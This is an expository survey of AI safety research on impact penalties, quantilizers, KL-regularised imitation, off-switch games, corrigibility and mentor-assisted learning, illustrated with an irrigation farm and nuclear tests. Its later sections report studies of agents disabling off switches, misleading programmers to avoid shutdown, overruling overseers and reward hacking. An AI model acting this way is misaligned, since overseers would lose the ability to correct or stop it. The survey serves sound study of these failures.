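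Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, an agent meant to make a one-legged robot hop forward got points for leaning forward, and it learned to fall over. Quantilizers beat full optimisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than it on the other two. This is reasonable evidence that quantilizers are safer than full optimisation, but it gives little reason to prefer them to imitating people.

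### Why staying close to an imitation of people can fail

A quantilizer needs to know what people would do, and an agent usually has to learn this from examples. Developers of language models use a related method, in which they first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the first model's behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail in new situations, even if the people in the examples would never behave badly.

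The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much more likely the agent's actions are under its own policy $\pi$ than under the imitation $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\xi(\text{actions})}\right]$$

It becomes infinite if the agent takes an action to which the imitator assigns zero probability. But a careful imitator rarely assigns zero probability to any action, especially in a situation it has never seen people face.

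The proof uses the same trick as the theorem about the pessimistic agent. For every model of how people behave, there is an altered copy in which they behave normally until some unprecedented event $E$, and then do whatever earns the most reward. No data from before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the imitator still gives the altered copies some probability. Once $E$ happens, the agent can follow them. The penalty for this depends mainly on how much code it takes to describe $E$ and the reward, not on how much human behaviour the imitator has studied. The altered copies give Cohen and Hutter's agent a reason to stop, but a reward-seeking agent that only has to resemble an imitation can exploit them.

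More data helps, but very slowly. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another experiment used Mixtral, a language model that could continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent learned to write the teacher's lines and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It found that if the teacher said nothing, the student also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a total KL budget of 20, the agent chose silence almost at once. With a budget of 10, it did so some of the time.

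A budget of 10 lets the agent adopt behaviour that has about a 1 in 22,000 chance under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original model better than the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time. Making the conversations longer didn't reduce the problem, because once the agent had used some of its budget to switch to silence, staying silent used almost none.

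The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can, with little penalty, amplify simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the whole theory, which also assumes that the behaviour is simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for other reasons.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its most probable models of human behaviour. If the true model is among them, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to real people. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks for help. In a very unfamiliar situation, the models' predictions may differ so much that the agent can't act at all. Nobody yet knows how to approximate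 this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think training several models in parallel might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

### What the rules would have advised before the first thermonuclear test

Before Ivy Mike in 1952, nobody had tested a full-scale thermonuclear device or set off an explosion of even one megaton. "An explosion larger than any before" is very simple to describe, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would have refused to cause it or would have asked its overseer, presumably the government that wanted the test. The agent would also have refused the much smaller Trinity test in 1945 and any harmless experiment that was equally new.

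The same rule would have given less protection against Castle Bravo, which did far more harm. After Mike, explosions of up to 10.4 megatons had a precedent, and Bravo's forecast yield was lower. An agent that trusted the forecast would have needed another reason to object, such as the test's new solid fuel or the presence of the people of Rongelap in their homes.

An infra-Bayesian agent could have made better use of what physicists knew in 1952. Its hypotheses could have included the energy argument against a fire in the atmosphere while leaving open where the debris would go. Whether it approved the test would then have depended on how much it valued the test and how probable it considered the open hypothesis. The history of earlier tests could hardly have settled either.

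A quantilizer's choice would have depended on whose behaviour counted as ordinary. Very few people would set off a thermonuclear bomb, but for American weapons planners in 1952 a test was the expected next step. An agent required to stay close to an imitation of those planners would have had the least guidance when it most needed it, because there was no record of how they behaved with a bomb of that size. An agent using inverse reward design might have recognised that nobody had specified the value of a vast radioactive cloud, but only if its model included the cloud.

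The most useful precaution at Mike was the evacuation of the nearest inhabited atoll. The pessimistic agent's theorem does not justify it, because in the altered copy all reward ends after the explosion, wherever the islanders are. An agent needs a model in which distance protects people to prefer a test with an evacuation to one without. The task force had such a model because it already knew about fallout.

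## Can a penalty on impact stand in for effects the agent cannot predict?

Impact penalties mostly don't work for effects that nobody has thought of, because the agent has to predict a change before it can penalise it. They do have the advantage that the designer doesn't have to list the possible harms and the agent doesn't have to plan for the worst case. They are more useful when the agent can foresee a change but doesn't know how much people would mind, or when its data record the loss without explaining it.

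### The general form

Most proposals fit a formula given by Lindner and colleagues:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the world would be in under some default course of events, and $d$ measures how far $s_t$ is from $b_t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much impact counts relative to the task reward.

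The penalty is designed so that a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that could save time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A well-chosen penalty weight $\lambda$ deters the first agent from breaking the vase but still lets the second make the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs.

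### Measuring lost options

The simplest distance measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has made harder to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x, y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x,y)}\big]$$

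where $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\ 0\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that was 10 steps away and is now 20 steps away adds about 0.09 to the sum. The state adds 0.90 if the agent can no longer reach it.

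In one test, the shortest route to a goal pushed a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushed the box sideways and left it movable. Neither route allowed a return to the exact starting position, so the simple measure penalised both equally, and the agent using it took the shorter one. The agent using relative reachability took the longer one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

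$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary goals can be random and don't have to include what people want, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. Wrecking a factory's machines, for instance, interferes with almost anything anyone might want from the factory. About five random goals were enough to stop an agent from wedging a crate in a corner.

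The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to turn the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its abilities. In the experiment, agents that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the agent with the full method left it alone.

### How a baseline can make an agent undo its own good work

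Measuring impact against the starting state, an obvious baseline, can penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can't reach any state in which the dish exists. Agents that used relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, which stopped the customer from eating it.

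Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this fault but creates another. In a second test, a vase was moving along a belt towards a fall, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as impact and is penalised at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent loses 15 points if it leaves the vase safe, but only a few if it puts the vase back and lets it break. Agents with this baseline often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. An irrigation agent rewarded for saving a crop from drought could have the same reason to let the crop die afterwards.

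Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put it back. But the comparison can miss delayed harm if it covers only the next moment. A vase dropped from a tall building is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore has to simulate and compare the later effects of acting and of doing nothing.

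Even the stepwise method can fail. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. The method penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the older baseline it would close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never acted.

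Lindner and colleagues explain that closing the door undoes a side effect of an action the agent took on the way to its task, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task. To tell the two cases apart, an agent needs to know which later events are consequences of completing the task. They suggest using a causal diagram for tasks with a clear end point, but have no solution for tasks that earn reward continuously, such as irrigation.

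Inaction is also a poor baseline when the agent is driving a car that would crash at the next bend if it did nothing. The baseline already includes a wrecked car, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling coffee in it. On the farm, the sensible baseline is to keep the pumps running as they are now, not to turn them off.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, return to the older baseline. They start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns a bonus for the tasks it could still complete. When actions have certain results, the bonus is

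$$\beta D \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n_i')}$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $n_i$ is the number of steps that task would take from the present state, and $n_i'$ is the number from the baseline state. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D$ is 1 once the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before then.

If the agent makes a task impossible, $n_i$ becomes infinite and the agent loses the bonus for it. If the task would have become impossible anyway, $n_i'$ is infinite and the agent gains nothing by preserving it, so it leaves the sushi alone. Without the baseline, the agent has a strong incentive to interfere. In a two-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$, it blocks a natural, irreversible change unless tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the old one.

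The future-task bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments, and the proof that it prevents interference covers only those environments. In tests where the agent collected two coins from among boxes, the future-task agent caused no side effects, while agents with no bonus, or with a bonus only for being able to return to the start, caused two per run. With three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using an approximation caused about one side effect per run.

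### A test in larger simulated worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward.

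The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated after 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% as many |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
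| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

It is surprising that a single uninformative goal helped in all four tasks, and this is the best evidence that the method can work beyond tiny grids. But the result depended heavily on $\lambda$. On the first task, with the settings used to compare different values, the averages were:

| Final $\lambda$ | Reward per episode | Side-effect score |
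|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At the highest penalty setting, the agent caused no harm because it had stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals didn't make the method more reliable either. With eight of them, reward fell to 0.2, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the drop.

Designers often begin with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that one step down may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something harmful. In SafeLife a designer can restart the game when this happens. The agents also trained for millions of steps, during which they could destroy patterns freely, and the researchers tested them in the same worlds they had trained in.

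### Why the penalty misses the seawater

The early grid experiments couldn't show what happens when the agent's model is incomplete. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. Most of the agents in *Conservative Agency* planned with a perfect model of the whole grid.

Suppose the irrigation agent uses attainable utility preservation with three auxiliary goals. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing, meaning it continues the present pumping. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the penalty is the sum of the changes in these values.

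| Other use of the farm | If the agent does nothing | New scheme, as predicted | New scheme, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing machinery | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Growing barley | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Supplying drinking water | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 18 |

If the new scheme earns a reward of 5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the agent calculates a score of $5 - 1 = 4$ and adopts the scheme. The true score is $5 - 18 = -13$. The agent measured impact sensibly and chose reasonable goals, but it calculated the penalty with the same model that left out the seawater.

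A larger $\lambda$ would save the farm only by luck. With $\lambda$ above 5, the agent would reject the scheme, along with every harmless plan that had the same reward and predicted penalty. If the model had predicted no change in any of the three goals, no value of $\lambda$ would make the agent reject the scheme. A penalty based on Bethe's estimate of the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would likewise have been far too small.

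Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted a relative reachability penalty to their box-pushing and driving simulations. With a perfect model of the side effects, the agent sometimes did about as well as one that knew every harm in advance. But it did badly when it had to learn the model from answers to random questions, however many it asked. They had to change the method to fit their setting, so this isn't a clean test of the original, but it suggests that much of the protection came from the model.

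Language models can now serve as general-purpose world models, but recent tests show that they are weak at predicting side effects. In *GlobeBench* (2026), 18 general models had a median score of 39.1% on 32 questions about how a change spreads through several parts of a simulated environment. A model specialised for simulation answered 15 correctly, which wasn't significantly better.

*CivWorldBench* (2026) tested predictions about interventions in simulated societies. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. Some predictions were too high and others too low. Raising $\lambda$ couldn't correct such errors in an impact penalty, because it multiplies the penalty for every effect by the same number.

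A more detailed model can cause the opposite problem. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. If an agent could predict this, it would find that almost every action has a large impact. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to stop acting or to need a $\lambda$ so low that the penalty no longer prevents real harm. A penalty that compared the probabilities of outcomes instead of exact futures might help, but nobody seemed to have built one when they wrote.

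### When a penalty helps all the same

Impact penalties work best when an agent doesn't know what people value. If the irrigation agent's model included salt, it could calculate the penalty of 18 without anyone telling it that people care about barley or drinking water, and it would then reject the scheme.

But the size of a change is only a rough guide to how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Attainable utility preservation could treat the two reactions differently if the designer chose suitable auxiliary goals, but then the designer again has to say what matters.

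A penalty can also cover an effect that nobody has explained, if the agent learns from data how actions reduce its options. One of the agents in *Conservative Agency* had no world model. It spent 4,000 episodes trying actions at random and learned how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards. It then passed four of the five tests, failing only the one with the off switch. An irrigation agent could learn similarly from the records of other coastal farms. If farms that pumped hard later became unable to grow barley, the agent could predict the loss without a variable for salt. This would work only if some farms had already suffered the damage and their records covered pumping rates like those in the new scheme. Turner and colleagues add that learned values may miss effects far from the agent.

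A cruder penalty might protect better against an effect with no record. If the agent lost points for every extra litre it took from the aquifer, it would have a reason to avoid the new scheme even if it predicted no harm. The SafeLife tests included a penalty of this type, which counted every cell that differed from its initial state. It prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks without random new cells. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing.

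Counting physical change also works only if the unknown harm grows with something the designers chose to count. The amount of extra water is a good indicator of the danger from seawater, but designers who didn't know about that danger would need another reason to count water. A penalty on disturbing matter near the Starfish Prime nuclear explosion would have missed its effect on street lights in Hawaii.

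Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, also object that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks all need a period of learning before they offer protection. If the agent learns in a simulator, the simulator may leave out the danger, and if it learns in the real world, nothing prevents a disaster in the meantime. Schimpf and Fluri argue from principle and report no experiments, but the SafeLife agents did need this kind of training.

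### Learning the penalty from complaints

Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent discover harms after deployment. It first collects feedback about its actions, then trains a statistical model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met, and finally plans again. The designer also sets a slack $\delta$, the amount of task reward the agent may give up. Roughly, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that minimises the learned penalty while satisfying

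$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta$$

where $V^*(s_0)$ is the best expected task reward from the starting state. To find the smallest slack that avoids the harm entirely, the method forbids every harmful action and calculates how much reward is lost. On the farm, the slack would have to be 300 units, the extra harvest predicted for the new scheme.

In the simulations, asking a person to approve or reject about 500 randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the harm. Corrections from a person needed fewer examples, but somebody had to watch the agent constantly. Human demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. The agent could also explore by itself. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest doing this in a simulator when real mistakes would be dangerous, but somebody must build the harm and its penalty into the simulator.

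The agent learned less well when its description of the world left out the relevant feature. Without information about the floor surface, for example, the box-pushing agent couldn't tell why it received complaints about pushing the box in some places and not in others. A person who knows what to protect can sometimes solve this by changing the environment instead of the agent's knowledge, for instance by removing the rug.

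The irrigation agent has a variable for the pumping rate, so a complaint could teach it that heavy pumping is harmful even if it never learned about salt. But the complaint would come too late. The method assumes that harm is survivable and visible immediately after the action, and the harm from salt is neither.

Agents can learn from mistakes more safely in software, because broken code is usually repairable. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for one another and sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in trap requests from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents find safer ways of granting favours. However, the researchers already knew which harm to penalise.

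### Adjusting λ after each loss

A designer doesn't have to choose $\lambda$ once and for all. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far their scores $q_i$ differ from their scores for a safe default action $a_0$:

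$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full loss raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps reverse the increase from one full loss.

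Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $T$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a level above which the agent always takes the default action. The proof is short. Losses above the target push $\lambda$ up, but it can't rise far beyond $\bar\lambda$, because from there the agent takes only the default action and causes no more loss. The total loss can therefore exceed $\alpha T$ by only a fixed amount. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

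A test of the method used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game in which the player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. A language model played 100 steps in each of ten runs, while five instances of a weaker model acted as overseers. The default action was the available one with the fewest ethical violations.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
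| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method came close to its targets, and with a 10% target it halved the violations while losing fairly little reward. The theorem alone guarantees much less over such a short game. With the experiment's settings of $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, for example, the bound after 100 steps would be 21% if $\bar\lambda$ were 1.

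The guarantee assumes that the default action is safe and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, and no action's gain in usefulness over the default exceeds $B$, then $\lambda = B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent the harm. For the irrigation agent, with a gain of 5 and a predicted penalty of 1, this gives $\lambda = 5$. As the predicted penalty approaches zero, the necessary $\lambda$ grows without limit. If none of the overseers has thought of seawater, the agent may get no warning from their scores about the new scheme.

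Delayed losses also weaken the bound. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds $D/T$ to it, so a five-year delay adds about 17 percentage points over a thirty-year plan with one decision a year. While the salt was spreading, each good harvest under the new scheme would lower $\lambda$ and make the agent less cautious.

Overman and Bayati say their method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which need separate monitoring of individual actions. If the farm counted ruining its soil as one loss in thirty yearly decisions, its loss rate would be 3.3%, within a 5% target.

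## When does deferring to people help, and when do they share the ignorance?

An agent that can't trust its own model can hand the decision, or a veto over it, to an overseer. This helps when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, such as how much people would mind a change or what happened when somebody tried it before. Deferring can't reveal an effect that neither of them knows about, but even an ignorant overseer may have good reasons to delay or refuse.

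### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering one action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how much the person would value the action.

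Suppose the irrigation agent could drain a marsh at the edge of the farm. It can predict the result exactly, but it doesn't know how people feel about the marsh. It thinks there is a 70% chance that they don't mind losing it, in which case draining it is worth 40, and a 30% chance that they mind a lot, in which case draining it is worth −60.

| Agent's choice | People don't mind (70%) | People mind (30%) | Expected value |
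|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the marsh at once | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 40 | 0 | 28 |

Waiting is worth 18 more than the next best choice, because the person stops the agent only when stopping is better. If $U$ is the value of the action to the person, and the person always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

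For the marsh, the gain is 18, the smaller of 28 and 18. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even an agent that is 99% sure nobody minds would gain 0.6 by waiting.

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $28 - 46e$, so the agent should still wait unless $e$ is above about 39%. For the agent that is 99% sure, the limit is only about 1.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that overruling people is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent whose confidence comes from a faulty model would overrule a competent adult for the same reason. Designers can't solve this by making the agent extremely unsure of everything, because that makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

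The new pumping scheme shows that the game helps little with ignorance of dynamics. The agent knows that the owner wants large harvests, predicts 300 extra units and gives no probability to any harm, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting. If the owner would wrongly stop one good plan in a hundred, it would expect waiting to lose 3 units on average. The agent therefore has no reason to ask about the scheme, which will ruin the soil, although it does have a reason to ask about the marsh.

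*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

An off switch is mainly a safeguard against errors that the designers failed to notice. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result doesn't survive such errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory of robots that learn what a person wants while helping that person.)

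In Carey's example, a system can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty system chooses the risky action whatever the person recommends. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no action is ever worth more than 2, the person would do better not to use the system.

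Adding a shutdown button partway through makes no difference, because the faulty system expects 54 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. Programmers could instead force the system to stop on command. The person could then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeyed, which would give an average result of 0.9. But the system will take a route on which the button doesn't work if that route reaches its goal.

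The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent correctly infers a person's wishes from their actions. An agent with the wrong sign never will, however much evidence it gets. Carey adds that an agent would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, and that nobody can do the necessary calculation. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to gaps in the world model. For example, an agent whose model leaves out seawater will treat an order to stop pumping as the person's mistake.

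Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already set a more demanding standard. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. The agent must let them alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible too.

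Uncertainty about goals may not be enough to make an agent let people stop it. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers expect to be able to stop it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is unsure only about the questions its designers left open.

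Choosing the right reward for shutting down is also hard. Suppose an agent gets 10 for normal work and 4 for shutting down on command, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. If the agent gave up 1 unit of its reward for work to lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by misleading the programmers, its expected reward would rise from 7 to 8.5. If shutting down gave a reward of 16 instead, the agent would want somebody to press the button and might behave alarmingly to make them do so. Setting both rewards to 10 removes both incentives, but it also removes any reason to keep the button working. Carey points out that the agent would then bypass the button for a trivial gain, such as using the button's parts for something else.

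Nayebi's recent paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five separate scores in strict order of priority. From highest to lowest, they reward waiting for the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The agent waits even when it is certain of being right, because waiting earns the score that outranks the others. This deals with overconfidence, but somebody has to answer every time.

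Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, since a corrigible agent can do harm on average and a beneficial one can resist shutdown. The proof that this design benefits people assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops the agent whenever acting has a worse expected result than stopping, given what the overseer has seen. An overseer who had never heard of seawater intrusion would miscalculate that expectation and let the new scheme go ahead.

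### Who knows more?

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

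| Person's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking, since old code does little harm even on the wrong system. So an agent can have a good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person.

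Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone, even if neither knows the whole truth. If one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can decide. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, make the agent defer less often. These results assume a single decision, a perfectly rational person and no downside to asking.

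A hydrologist who could see all the irrigation agent's data would know more than the agent, so the agent should defer. But an owner can't improve the agent's prediction if the agent already knows everything the owner knows about aquifers. If neither has any idea about seawater, the soil will be ruined whether or not the agent asks.

### Learning by asking for help

Asking is most useful when trying things out is too dangerous. In a problem Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", an agent must choose between a permanently good action and a permanently bad one, and can't tell them apart on its own. If it has a mentor (their word for an overseer who shows the agent what to do) who knows which is which, it only needs to ask once.

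Most agents face a long series of less dramatic choices. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues multiplies the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks soon add up:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance, it would need a risk of about one in 100,000 per step. It can learn about these risks only from the mentor's answers, because it sees whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely one was.

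In general, the agent can't meet both of its goals, which are to survive almost as often as the mentor would and to ask for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and the wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and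 its chance of survival is roughly

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

The agent can achieve both aims if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. At each step, it uses the mentor's past answers to choose a likely action, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. Learning keeps its mistakes few, and the similarity check keeps each one from being very dangerous.

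This works only if what is safe in one situation is nearly safe in a similar one. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the action the mentor would take there. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$, the assumption is

$$\big|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ is a constant. In words, if the agent borrows the mentor's action from a situation close by, it adds little risk. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's behaviour is easy to learn.

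The 2025 paper extends the result to environments in which damage carries over from one step to the next, and it guarantees reward as well as survival. It compares an agent and a mentor that start in the same place and then each face the consequences of their own choices. If the agent enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven, the agent gets less reward than the mentor at every later step. The proof splits the total shortfall into how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its choices are in those situations. A method that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both parts small, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

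The rate of asking falls very slowly when a situation has many features. With $n$ features, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Leaving aside constants, that means about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one feature, but about 530,000 for ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting with a set of existing data could reduce the number of questions. They also assume that the agent can observe its whole situation, but the irrigation agent doesn't measure salt.

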